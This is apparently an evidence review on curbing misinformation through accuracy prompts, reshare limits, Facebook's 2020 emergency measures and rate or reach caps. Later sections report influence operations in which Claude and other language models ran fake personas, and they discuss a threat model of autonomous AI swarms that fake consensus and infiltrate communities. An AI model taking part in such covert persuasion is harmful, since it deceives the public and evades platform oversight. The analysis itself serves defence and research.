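A separate group reached a similar result while testing whether people would share less false news if they felt more warmly towards the other party. In *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024) found that warmer feelings did not reduce false news sharing, but a reminder about accuracy modestly improved discernment.

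Most of this research is American, but *Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* tested several measures on Facebook Messenger during the pandemic. A nudge to consider accuracy reduced the sharing of misinformation by 4.9%, or 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 4.2 points). Warning flags and suggestions of related articles, both of which platforms already used, had no effect. Participants knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than usual.

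### Both kinds of prompt in one experiment

Comparing an added step on one platform with a reminder on another gives only a rough answer, because the users, posts and measures all differ. Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023), in *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, tested the two side by side. During the 2022 US midterm campaign, they showed 3,501 American Twitter users four political tweets, two true and two false. One false tweet said the Supreme Court had voted to ban condoms. Participants could then share one of the tweets on their own account, or none.

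The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. The first chose straight away. The second had to click once more to confirm. The third saw a request to think carefully and a reminder that a lot of false news was circulating. The fourth could read fact-checks of the two false tweets, and the fifth had to rate all four tweets for accuracy and political slant before choosing. The table applies the estimated effects to the first group's rates.

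| Before choosing | Chose a false tweet | Chose a true tweet | False tweets as a share of those chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 28% | 30% | 49% |
| Extra click | 24% | 30% | 45% |
| Reminder about false news | 17% | 38% | 30% |
| Offer of fact-checks | 14% | 22% | 40% |
| Rating the tweets first | 14% | No significant change | About a third |

The extra click had the smallest effect on the sharing of false tweets. The offer of fact-checks reduced false sharing a lot but also made people less likely to share true tweets. The reminder reduced false sharing nearly as much and barely changed total sharing, which platforms that depend on engagement would presumably like.

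I don't expect the rise in true sharing to carry over to a real feed. Participants could choose only one tweet, so anyone who gave up a false tweet but still wanted to share something had to pick a true one. On Twitter, they could have shared any other tweet or kept scrolling. The table also counts choosing a tweet as sharing it, but in the first group 58% chose a tweet and only 11% completed all the steps needed to post it. Still, these problems apply to all five groups, so they are unlikely to explain why the reminder did better than the extra click.

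In an earlier experiment, the psychologist Lisa Fazio asked participants to explain how they knew that a headline was true or false before they said whether they would share it. As Guriev and colleagues describe her results, 57% of the control group were at least somewhat likely to share one or more false headlines, compared with 39% of those who had to explain. Willingness to share true headlines did not change. A review of such interventions, *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), connects this research to the United Nations' "Pause" campaign, which asked people to wait before sharing content about Covid-19. A pause alone is closer to the extra click than to Fazio's experiment, which also made participants think about whether the headline was true.

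### Prompts that react to the content

Platforms can also limit prompts to posts they suspect are harmful. In the weeks around the 2020 election, Twitter warned users who were about to share a tweet it had labelled as misleading. Quote tweets of labelled tweets fell by 29%, which the company attributed to the warning, according to MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020). The fall is more striking because quote tweets in general were rising over roughly the same period due to the new retweet button.

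TikTok tested a similar prompt on videos whose claims fact-checkers could not verify. It labelled the videos and asked anyone who tried to share one whether they were sure. In 2021 the company reported that people shared the labelled videos 24% less often.

In another test, a randomised trial, Twitter asked users to review a reply before posting it if software had detected harmful language. Katsaros and colleagues reported in 2022 that prompted users posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group. Jahn and colleagues call the trial promising.

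These prompts leave most harmless posts alone, so they avoid the main problem with the quote-tweet change. But they depend on the platform recognising harmful content in time, and they can't work where it cannot read the messages, as on WhatsApp. The first two results come from the companies themselves, and neither is as informative as a published trial. Twitter's 29% could include a decline in interest after the election.

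### Do the effects last?

The Facebook trial found an effect within the hour but none over the full three weeks, even among people who had recently shared misinformation. Lin and colleagues think one reminder probably has little effect after the browsing session in which it appears. Sharing over three weeks also varies a lot from person to person, so the trial could have missed a small lasting effect.

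On Twitter, the effect did not decline during the campaign. The team had prepared 50 different videos so that people would not learn to ignore them, and it considers this variety critical. But the campaign lasted only about eight days, and no group of users saw the same reminder every time, so the trial can't show how quickly people would start ignoring a standard pop-up. Someone who shares ten posts a day would see a fixed prompt 300 times in a month.

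Ads have worked less well when they ask for a lasting change. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025) showed ads to 28,582 users of X (formerly Twitter) who followed accounts that spread health misinformation. The ads asked them to follow a health institution or a health influencer. Few users clicked, and the ads did not change whom users followed. The paper also reports that restrictions on data access since the platform changed owners have made large experiments there harder.

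### Less sharing or better sharing

In the simulation by Jahn and colleagues, friction improved quality only if users learned from it, which shows why the two kinds of prompt have different effects. The simulation has 1,000 users, each with a feed of the 15 latest posts from the accounts they follow. When users act, they are equally likely to write a new post or re-share one from their feed. Every post has unrelated scores for quality and for how engaging it is, and low scores are more common than high ones. Without any intervention, users choose posts to re-share based on how engaging they are.

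Friction is the probability, f, that an attempt to re-share a post fails, regardless of the post's content. The blocked posts are therefore no worse on average than the ones that get through, which is similar to what happened to the news outlets on Twitter.

A second probability, ℓ, represents learning. It is the chance that a user who has run into friction before chooses the next post by its quality. A new post has an average quality of about 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. With f at 0.1, which blocks one action in 20, the average quality of what users see rises to about 0.47 if ℓ is 1 and to 0.41 if ℓ is 0.5. Heavier friction adds nothing because it stops people who have learned to choose good posts from sharing them.

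Even in the best case, the improvement is partial. The rank correlation between posts' popularity and their quality never rose above 0.139, where 1 would mean the best posts were always the most shared.

The model's assumptions about learning are more optimistic than the evidence supports. A user counts as having learned after a single encounter with friction, and this status never expires. With f at 0.1, about 95% of users would have encountered friction within 60 actions, which helps explain why so little friction is enough. The parameter ℓ allows for mistakes and forgetting, but at a constant rate, however long ago the prompt appeared. If a reminder wears off within a browsing session, as the Facebook trial suggests, a platform would have to keep repeating it and would run into the problem of people ignoring it.

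Jahn and colleagues propose a short quiz on the platform's rules, shown at random to people who are about to share or like something. Answering questions might help people remember the rules better than seeing an ad they can scroll past. But a quiz is also more annoying, and nobody has yet shown that knowing a platform's rules makes people better at spotting false posts.

### How large the effects are, and where they come from

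Survey experiments typically find that accuracy reminders reduce people's willingness to share false claims by 9% to 10%. One study of more than 34,000 people in 16 countries found a 9.4% reduction. The field trials found reductions of 2.6% to 6.3% among people who had recently shared misinformation. Lin and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. Everyone in a survey sees the reminder, while many Facebook users scroll past an ad. Researchers know which claims in a survey are false, but errors in classifying real posts make any effect look smaller. People may also be bad at predicting their own behaviour. A pop-up that users had to dismiss might work better than an ad, but the field trials did not test one.

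Reminders also can't stop people who believe what they are sharing. In the survey experiments, reminders reduced sharing only to the extent that people already thought the content was inaccurate. This limits what reminders could do against a determined partisan or a paid campaigner. In *From likes to trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) observe that falsehoods still spread rapidly around the world despite many such attempts to change users' behaviour.

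Guriev and colleagues go furthest in explaining why prompts work at all. In their model, the value that a person gets from sharing a post is

V = a + bν + cπ + dνπ,

where ν is how likely the person thinks the post is to be true, π is how well it fits his or her politics, and a is the post's general appeal. The person shares if the best available post is worth more than the effort of sharing it. The weight b comes from reputation, since people who pass on false stories risk looking ignorant to friends who know better.

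A prompt could therefore work by changing what people believe (ν), by making them care more about their reputation, or by making sharing take more effort. More effort discourages people from sharing both true and false posts, while a greater concern for reputation discourages them from sharing false posts and encourages them to share true ones. When the researchers fitted the model to their data, changes in belief explained almost none of the effect of any treatment. Even the fact-checks worked mainly through effort and reputation, although they made people slightly less likely to believe the false tweets. The reminder took participants about as much effort as the extra click but did far more to make them think about their reputation. The 2022 version of the Kenya and Nigeria study suggests a similar mechanism, in which people who are asked about accuracy also learn that their peers care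 about it and become warier of posting something false in public.

The prompts that have worked on people relied on their limited patience, their wandering attention and their wish not to look foolish in front of people they know. An AI agent can make an extra click with almost no effort, and it has no friends to look foolish in front of. The wording of a reminder could still affect what a language model does, but it would have to work through a different mechanism, and the results from human users are not evidence that it does.

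## What happened when platforms removed reshares or throttled fast-spreading posts?

Around the 2020 US election, Facebook let researchers remove all reshared posts from some volunteers' feeds. Separately, it limited the spread of suspect content for all its US users. People saw less misinformation in both cases, though only the experiment can show what caused the drop. It is much less clear whether either measure benefited anyone.

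### A feed without reshares

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, randomly assigned consenting US users to either a normal Facebook feed or one without reshared posts for three months. Participants still saw original posts from friends and from the Pages and Groups they followed. The change resembled a depth cap of zero, but it applied only to what participants received, and everyone else could keep resharing as before.

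The study was part of a partnership between Meta, Facebook's owner, and outside academics. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), Facebook advertised the study to 14.6 million users, and 193,880 (1.3%) agreed to share their activity and answer surveys. Volunteers in the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average US user, so the researchers weighted their main results to represent the whole user base.

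Removing reshares substantially reduced the amount of political news people saw, including news from untrustworthy sources. Iyer reports that the share from untrustworthy sources was 6.2% in the control group and 2.5% in the group without reshares. Participants without reshares also clicked and reacted less overall, and clicked on partisan news less often. They spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group and did not move to other platforms in significant numbers. This is a real loss for a company that sells advertising, but a small one for such a drastic change.

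People without reshares also knew less about recent news. Reshares had brought them reliable reporting as well as rumours, and if anything amplified the reliable reporting somewhat more. This loss of knowledge is well established for the kind of heavy user who volunteers for a study. It is uncertain for everyone else, because the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero once they weighted the results to represent all users.

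The researchers found no significant change in hostility between parties or in disagreement over issues, although they had expected polarisation to fall. They also detected no change in trust in the media, belief in the legitimacy of the election, support for political violence, or participants' judgements of whether factual claims were accurate. The last result is the most relevant here because it comes closest to testing whether people who see less misinformation also believe less of it.

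### Why this does not settle what a platform-wide cap would do

The experiment measured how missing viral posts affects a person when almost everyone else still sees them. Facebook had about 208 million adult US users whose politics Meta could estimate, and fewer than one in 1,000 of them would have lost reshares even if the experiment had hidden them from every volunteer. Nearly all of a participant's friends still saw viral posts and could repeat what they had read in a comment, a post of their own or a conversation. Hiding reshares from one person leaves the reproduction number, R, almost unchanged, while hiding them from everyone would end spread through the reshare button.

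*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Facebook showed users a message that let them announce they had voted and see how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 among their friends. A study that compared only individuals would have found less than a fifth of the total effect.

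Three months may also be too short to change political views. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of people who learned a language with an app and then stop using it for a week. They would still speak the language, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Someone who has spent ten years forming political views partly on Facebook may likewise keep them through one autumn without reshares.

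Interactions between users can also dampen an effect or even reverse it. If nobody could reshare, people determined to spread a falsehood might copy it into new posts, as some WhatsApp users in Brazil did. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against a platform-wide cap.

An average can also hide rare cases. If removing reshares had kept one person in 10,000 from attacking a polling station, the benefit would have been considerable, but no survey of this size would have detected it.

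### Facebook's emergency measures

For the election, Facebook's civic integrity team had prepared 63 emergency measures, which the company called "break the glass" measures. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, pieced together a timeline from a leaked congressional memo, press reports and Jeff Horwitz's book *Broken Code*. The study's academic researchers had asked Meta for details, but it refused, saying the measures might work less well in future if people knew how they worked.

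The first major measure, on 9 October 2020, was a "virality circuit breaker" that slowed the distribution of links to unfamiliar websites that might contain misinformation. On 15 October, Facebook limited each user to 100 invitations to a group, down from a limit that may have been as high as 2,250.

Facebook added more measures later in October, such as demoting posts that might incite violence. On 5 November, two days after the vote, it also reduced the distribution of posts that users were resharing in long chains, which is close to a soft depth cap. It added friction by making people click through a notice before sharing election content and by requiring some groups' administrators to approve every post. It also demoted posts that matched keywords for voter fraud claims, and posts by users who had repeatedly shared content fact-checkers had rated false.

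The limit on invitations had little visible effect on the movement that most worried Facebook. The first "Stop the Steal" group appeared on 4 November and had more than 360,000 members when the company removed it the next day. Copycat groups then grew quickly. In the largest of them, 137 accounts had brought in 67% of the members, and each of those accounts had invited more than 500 people to groups, five times the new limit. The timeline doesn't include an explanation, but if the limit applied to each group separately, they could have got around it by inviting people to several groups. Facebook found that these accounts worked together and lied about their locations.

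Facebook began to lift the measures at the end of November. The circuit breaker ended on 1 or 10 December, depending on the source. The company restored several measures on 6 January 2021, the day of the Capitol attack.

### Misinformation while the measures ran

González-Bailón and colleagues studied about a billion posts that US adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. They had the full tree of who reshared from whom for the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares. About 114,000 of these posts carried a "false" rating that originated with fact-checkers, and they counted those as misinformation.

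The number of these large misinformation cascades fell by about 90% between 1 July and 1 December, compared with about 70% for political posts and 30% for all posts. Daily views of misinformation dropped from around 50 million in July to almost none just before the election. Views jumped the day after the vote and fell again in the second half of November. In early to mid December, as Facebook lifted the measures, the number of large misinformation cascades rose about tenfold.

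Large misinformation cascades also shrank, from an average of 770 reshares before 9 October to 495 during the next two months, a fall of 36%. The average for political posts fell by 8% and the average for all posts by 2%. The reduction was far more selective than the one from Twitter's quote-tweet prompt, presumably because many of the measures targeted suspect content or sources.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to the emergency measures, and González-Bailón and colleagues call their analysis descriptive. The decline began in July, three months before the circuit breaker, so the measures can't explain all of it. The researchers think Facebook was probably also tightening its moderation in other ways as the election approached. They consider a natural decline unlikely because interest in politics should have been rising at the time. The December rebound also fits their explanation,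 since December is not usually a busy month for political rumours, but in 2020 claims of a stolen election were still building towards 6 January.

If the measures did work, the circuit breaker probably contributed little. It applied to links, but ordinary users started 89% of the large misinformation cascades, and most user posts contain no link. Throttling long reshare chains is more likely to have helped. Misinformation cascades had longer and narrower chains than other cascades of the same size, so any limit on chain length would have affected them more, without anyone having to judge what was false.

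That pattern may have resulted from earlier limits. Before the election, Facebook reduced the visibility of Pages with two false posts in 90 days and of Groups with three, but individual users did not face the same penalty. Misinformation then travelled mainly from person to person, and about 1% of users did most of the resharing. A depth cap might work less well on a platform where the same people could still broadcast to large audiences.

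However, one emergency measure appeared to have minimal effects, according to a study by Bandy and Diakopoulos cited by González-Bailón and colleagues. The measure was meant to make news from credible sources more visible after the election.

### The dispute over the election experiments

The emergency measures overlapped with experiments Meta ran with academics, and critics argue that this distorted the results. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) focuses on a sister study, also led by Guess, that gave some users a feed in reverse chronological order. For much of that experiment, Facebook's normal ranked feed included emergency measures designed to protect against misinformation. The proportion of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which made the ranking algorithm itself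 look like a protection.

Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset of news-link views and estimated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. If a fall of that size had applied throughout the experiment, the ranked feed's advantage would have been about 22% without it, roughly half of what the study reported. The true correction is probably smaller, because the period they identify covers only about 51 of the experiment's 91 days.

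The original researchers replied that their results applied only to the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that the paper had acknowledged this. They maintained that their overall conclusions still held, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. A later critique, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the measures. The objection seems fair, because readers couldn't learn from a general warning about other algorithms that the algorithm had changed halfway through the study.

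The emergency measures probably affected the reshare experiment too, though Bagchi and colleagues did not criticise it. Both of its groups used Facebook while the company was suppressing viral falsehoods, so removing reshares took fewer falsehoods out of people's feeds than it would have in an ordinary year. The comparison between the groups is still valid for that period, and they saw quite different amounts of untrustworthy news. But although removing reshares had no effect on beliefs in the experiment, it may have one at other times.

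### A model of several measures together

Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) simulated such measures in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, using Twitter data from the same election, because nobody could test the measures on a whole platform. They started with just over a billion election-related posts, in which analysts had identified 430 false or misleading stories. From these they extracted bursts of rapid sharing and kept the 454 bursts that their model could reproduce, which contained about 10.5 million posts in total.

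The model works in steps of five minutes. The expected number of posts in each step is

exp(α + βv),

where v is the story's "virality", a measure of how much attention it is getting. After each step, v decays a little as people lose interest, and then increases by the logarithm of the total number of followers of everyone who has just posted. The parameter α sets the background rate of posting and β sets how strongly attention turns into new posts. The researchers fitted the model to each burst separately and drew follower counts from the accounts that had really posted at that point. They did not model who follows whom. With no measures in place, the simulations produced a total of 10.8 million posts, close to the real figure.

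The researchers then repeated the simulations with different measures. Removal stops all posts on a story after a delay. A circuit breaker multiplies v by a constant below 1. A nudge, such as an accuracy reminder, reduces every poster's follower count by a set percentage. Each interval in the table has an 89% probability of containing the true value if the model is right.

| Simulated measure | Reduction in posts | 89% interval |
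|---|---|---|
| Remove every story after 30 minutes | 93.8% | 92.9–94.4% |
| Remove every story after 4 hours | 55.6% | 50.7–59.2% |
| Circuit breaker on every story after 4 hours, 10% lower virality | 45.3% | 39.4–49.8% |
| Nudge that reduces sharing by 5% | 15.2% | 3–24.3% |
| Nudge that reduces sharing by 10% | 26.4% | 18.1–33.5% |
| Ban verified accounts after three false stories | 12.7% | 2.3–23% |
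| Modest combination | 53.3% | 48.2–58.2% |
| Aggressive combination | 63.0% | 58.4–66.9% |

The circuit breaker's 10% reduction in virality had almost as much effect as deleting everything, but the reduction is much harsher than it sounds because virality is measured on a logarithmic scale. If the people who post in one step have a million followers between them, taking 10% off the logarithm is like reducing that audience to about 250,000. A 10% cut to the audience itself would leave 900,000. The result therefore supports strong throttling after four hours, but provides little evidence about the effect of a mild slowdown.

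The modest combination uses the circuit breaker on only 5% of stories, after two hours, and removes a fifth of those after four hours. Even if it removed all of those stories, it would cut posts by only about 5% on average. Most of the 53% must come from the other measures, which are a 10% nudge, permanent bans for accounts that had disappeared from Twitter by early 2021, and a three-strikes rule for verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers. The effect of the permanent bans is hard to judge because the paper reports it as 30%, which is outside its stated interval of 10.2% to 22.7%, so one of those figures must be wrong.

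Assuming a 10% effect for the nudge is also optimistic, since accuracy reminders had smaller effects in the field trials on Facebook and Twitter. The 5% row is closer to those results, and its interval ranges from almost nothing to a quarter.

The model also leaves out stories that spread with help from outside Twitter. Bak-Coleman and colleagues excluded the claims about Dominion voting machines, one of the best-known falsehoods of the election, because people discussed them heavily for long periods, and they note that the model would probably fail for stories with substantial news coverage. A platform's limits would presumably be weakest against stories like that. The model counts every post about a false story, including replies that dispute it, so fewer posts may also mean fewer corrections. The researchers say it remains unclear how smaller bursts would reduce harm.

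### From exposure to belief

Other experiments from the 2020 election also changed what people saw without detectably changing what they thought. As Iyer summarises them, the chronological feed increased the share of untrustworthy content by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half, but polarisation and knowledge of the news stayed the same. Another experiment cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This reduced exposure to misinformation, but it too had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes.

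The researchers suggested several reasons. Political news makes up a small part of most people's feeds, and Facebook is only one of the places where they hear about politics. Persuasion is also difficult, especially during a bitter presidential campaign. If that is right, caps may help more with subjects people have not yet made up their minds about, such as a new disease or an unfamiliar local rumour, though these experiments did not test that.

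The best hint of an effect on belief comes from an experiment with a much blunter treatment, account deactivation. The study covered 19,857 people on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram, and the researchers randomly chose some of them to stay off the platform for six weeks before the election. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) reports that leaving Facebook may have reduced belief in misinformation circulating online. Leaving Facebook also reduced knowledge of general news and had no significant effect on an overall index of knowledge.

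People who leave Facebook stop seeing friends' photos, groups and advertisements as well as viral posts, so even a firm result would not show that viral posts were responsible. But as in the reshare experiment, people who saw less misinformation also missed real news. Measures that target suspect content might avoid this, but nobody appears to have tested whether Facebook's emergency measures changed how much its users knew about the news.

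### Harms that nobody measured

Limits on resharing can clearly reduce the amount of misinformation people see. There is little evidence that this changes what they believe, and none of these studies shows that it reduced harm outside the platform.

The gap is most obvious for violence. The reshare experiment included a survey measure of support for political violence, but support is far more common than violence, and a change in one need not mean a change in the other. Facebook's internal metrics for violence and incitement returned to their pre-election level within about a month of the November measures, according to Horwitz, but those metrics track what people post. Facebook had lifted many of the measures by the time of the attack on the Capitol. With one attack and nothing to compare it with, no one can say whether keeping the measures would have made a difference. No one appears to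 have tested whether WhatsApp's forwarding limits prevented any mob killings in India.

None of the studies measured fraud or harassment, and the lack of an effect on political attitudes is weak evidence about either. A scam succeeds when someone hands over money or a password, whatever their politics, so halving a scam's reach could plausibly cut its victims by about half, unless the scammer was already targeting the most vulnerable people. The effect on harassment is harder to predict. When a thousand people each send one abusive message to the same person, none of them comes near a cap on how many recipients they can reach. A cap could still help by keeping the post that provoked them from reaching all of them.

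## How much of the harm from automated accounts depends on speed and volume?

A rate cap can prevent harm only if the harm requires many actions, and a reach cap only if it requires a large audience. On Twitter, a small number of very active accounts spread much of the low-quality news, but many of those accounts were run by people rather than bots. Influence campaigns that use language models have mostly reached few people when they relied on volume. Some of the harms these campaigns attempted required very little volume.

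### Bots and low-credibility news

The dispute over bots goes back to the 2016 US election. For *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2017), Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues collected 13.6 million tweets that linked to articles from 120 websites with a record of publishing false or misleading news. They scored accounts with Botometer, which estimates how automated a Twitter account is on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted those above 0.5 as bots. In a random sample of accounts that shared the articles, 6% were bots by this measure, and these bots posted 31% of the tweets.

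The average bot therefore posted about seven times as much as the average human account. If a rate cap had held the bots to the human average, the total number of tweets would have fallen by about 27%, even if people had kept tweeting as before.

The full effect could have been larger, because people did most of the retweeting and retweeted bots as much as they retweeted each other. Human tweets about an article also rose more than proportionally with bot tweets, except for articles from fact-checking sites. Shao and colleagues read this as a sign that bots amplify an article's reach among people. It might also mean that some articles appeal to both people and bot operators.

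Bots were especially common among the accounts that shared a viral article in the first few seconds. The researchers conjecture that this early sharing helps an article spread. But they examined the timing only for the 1,000 most viral articles, so the result doesn't show how often bots shared an article just as early and it failed to spread. An account that automatically posts everything from one website will be among the first to share every article there, including those that few people go on to share.

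An account that shares each new article once, within seconds, may never come near a daily cap, but a short compulsory delay before anyone could reshare a new link would remove its head start. The study also found accounts that posted the same article hundreds or even thousands of times, and a daily cap would do more against those.

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral reached a different conclusion in 2018 after studying stories that fact-checkers had rated true or false. Bots accelerated both kinds about equally, and false stories spread faster than true ones even with the bots removed. They concluded that people were responsible for the difference. If so, a cap on bots would slow true and false news alike, and false news would still spread faster.

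Shao and colleagues argue that the two studies don't contradict each other. Theirs covered many more articles, most of which nobody had fact-checked, and it counted bots that reshared links people had posted first. The studies also measured different things. If bots posted a third of the tweets about true stories and a third of those about false ones, they would be a large part of the traffic but wouldn't explain any of the gap between true and false stories.

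Shao and colleagues also removed accounts one at a time from the retweet network to test which mattered most. Removing the most influential accounts, few of which were likely to be bots, worked best. Removing the likeliest bots was the next best way to reduce the number of articles in circulation, and removing the most active accounts was less efficient. This favours limiting the audience of large accounts over limiting how often anyone posts, although the test assumes that nobody would have found the same articles elsewhere.

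### People who share all day

Heavy sharing does not require automation. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) tracked 664,391 accounts, each matched to US voter records, during the 2020 election campaign. Of these accounts, 2,107 (0.3%) posted 80% of the links to fake news sites. The owners of those 2,107 accounts were 58 years old on average, and about three-quarters of their tweets were retweets.

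About 5.2% of the registered voters in the panel followed at least one of these "supersharers". By comparison, an estimated 3.4% of Americans on Twitter followed an account controlled by Russia's 2016 influence operation.

Most supersharers seem to have retweeted by hand. They posted at about the same times of day as other users and were no more likely to use apps that can tweet automatically. The researchers checked supersharers with Botometer scores of at least 0.7 and judged only 7.1% of them to be possible bots, when well-calibrated scores would have meant at least 70%. A cap that applied only to automated accounts would therefore have missed roughly nine in ten supersharers.

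The study can't show how much bots contributed on Twitter as a whole, because matching accounts to real voters excludes most bots. This also helps explain Botometer's poor performance, since most accounts flagged as bots will be human when the group has hardly any bots. Botometer may have done better on the accounts from 2016, but the 6% and 31% figures are less certain than they look.

In their *Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024), the researchers estimated what a daily limit on retweets would have done.

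| Retweets allowed per day | Supersharers affected | Ordinary users affected | Supersharers' fake news removed | Supersharers' other news removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.7% | 0.9% | 42.4% | 45.6% |
| 100 | 65.0% | 0.2% | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| 200 | 34.7% | 0.01% | 12.5% | 14.7% |

Since supersharers posted 80% of the panel's fake news, the 50-retweet limit would have removed about a third of the total while hardly affecting ordinary users. The platform could also apply it without identifying which accounts are bots. However, the limit would have affected nearly half of the people who shared the most political news from other sources. For every fake news link it removed from a supersharer's account, it would have removed about five links to other political news, so fake news would have made up a slightly larger share of what remained.

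The estimate also assumes that a cap wouldn't change what people choose to retweet. Someone limited to 50 retweets a day might stop retweeting jokes but still retweet stories about election fraud.

A more selective measure would have removed more fake news. If Twitter had suspended the 1,639 accounts that shared the most fake news in August, the panel would have shared 67% less of it from September to November, provided the owners did not return under other names. But unlike a retweet limit, suspension requires someone to decide which sources are fake.

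### Influence campaigns that use language models

Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes one of the first documented campaigns in which a language model managed the accounts. A commercial operator used Anthropic's model, Claude, to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. Claude wrote comments in character and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post.

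The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real users, but nothing they posted went viral. The operator preferred long-term engagement that promoted moderate political views. If 100 personas had contacted 50,000 people over three months, each would have contacted five or six people a day. A rate cap low enough to interfere with them would also have restricted many ordinary users.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine more influence operations. It rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. The table shows six of the nine.

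| Operation | Known output or size | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | One |
| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | Two |
| Election manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| Fabricated news for rural Bangladesh | At least 300 false stories | Three |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |
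| Russian-run content for a radio station in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts | Four |

Volume was a poor guide to reach. The French agency's articles, in about 20 languages, drew little visible engagement from real readers. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media carried the material to their existing audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains a similar finding, that engagement seemed to depend more on the popularity of the accounts that posted the content than on whether AI had produced it.

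On this evidence, rate caps would interfere most with the operations that reached the fewest people. A reach cap on popular accounts would address the source of the problem more directly, but it would not apply to a radio station.

This evidence is limited because Anthropic shut down several of the operations before they could find an audience, and because mass production may be easier to notice than a quiet campaign. The Breakout Scale is also coarse. The Bangladeshi operation is in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, even though Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience.

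Companies can also see only how their own models are used. The Chinese and Iranian groups and the Israeli firms in the New York Times investigation used Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. The Jerusalem Post reported that, according to US officials, these were among the first campaigns in which agents built on such models handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. In most of Anthropic's cases, people still chose the targets and the message. The Kenyan operator, for example, settled the main political points before using Claude to turn them into tweets. There is therefore little direct evidence about campaigns that agents run on their own.

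### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, later published in *Science*, that past failures may be a poor guide to what comes next. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adjust to people's responses. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

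Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter depended on human staff. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits of cost, speed and experimentation that held such operations back. They say the resulting harms are possible but not inevitable, and expect platform design and commercial incentives to affect how serious those harms become.

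Rapid experimentation is the part of the argument that most obviously depends on speed. A swarm could try many versions of a message, measure the response and spread the most successful. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that agents could run thousands of experiments an hour. But 1,000 accounts limited to 50 posts a day each could still publish about 2,000 versions an hour. A cap on each account would slow such a swarm only if the operator had few accounts, and how many an operator can obtain is a separate problem.

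False consensus depends more on the number of apparent speakers than on how often each one speaks. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, which is reasonable only if those others reached it independently. Suppose a reader thinks a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and each independent report would double the odds. Ten such reports would raise the odds to 1,024 to 1. But if one operator wrote all ten and posted each from a different account, together they deserve no more weight than a single report, which would raise the odds only to 2 to 1. A reader who took them as independent would be misled even though each account posted only once.

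The swarm's agents, active around the clock, could also join a community, earn its trust and gradually change what its members talk about. Schroeder and colleagues mainly propose detecting coordination, strengthening proof of identity and making manipulation less profitable. Because these accounts would behave like patient, ordinary members, such defences make more sense than a rate cap.

Evidence from 2026 does not yet show a swarm having the effects they describe. The platform aimed at Malaysia had several of the parts needed, including about 1,000 accounts and messages tailored to each of the 222 parliamentary constituencies. Its dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one official's account, but these were the operator's own figures. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread into genuine communities.

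### Which harms a cap would affect

A cap binds if it prevents something an account would otherwise have done. The table shows roughly whether a cap would bind for each of five kinds of harm, assuming the cap applies to each account separately.

| Harm | Would a rate cap bind? | Would a reach cap bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding a platform or the web with content | Yes, if a few accounts do most of the posting | Only on posts that find an audience |
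| Coordinated endorsement | Rarely, since one action per account can be enough | Yes, if it limits the total audience of the promoted post |
| Slow infiltration by credible personas | No | Only after a persona has gained a large following |
| One-to-one persuasion | Only on the number of conversations | Only on messages sent to many people at once |
| A single damaging act | No | Only if the harm depends on a large audience |

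A rate cap can miss flooding, which seems its most natural target, because an operator can flood the web without any one site publishing much. The French agency's 8,913 articles average about 127 per site. Over six months, that would be less than one a day, which is slow even for a local newspaper. A rate cap works better when a few accounts produce most of the material, as on Moltbook, where Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, found that about 4% of the agents posting political propaganda produced half of it.

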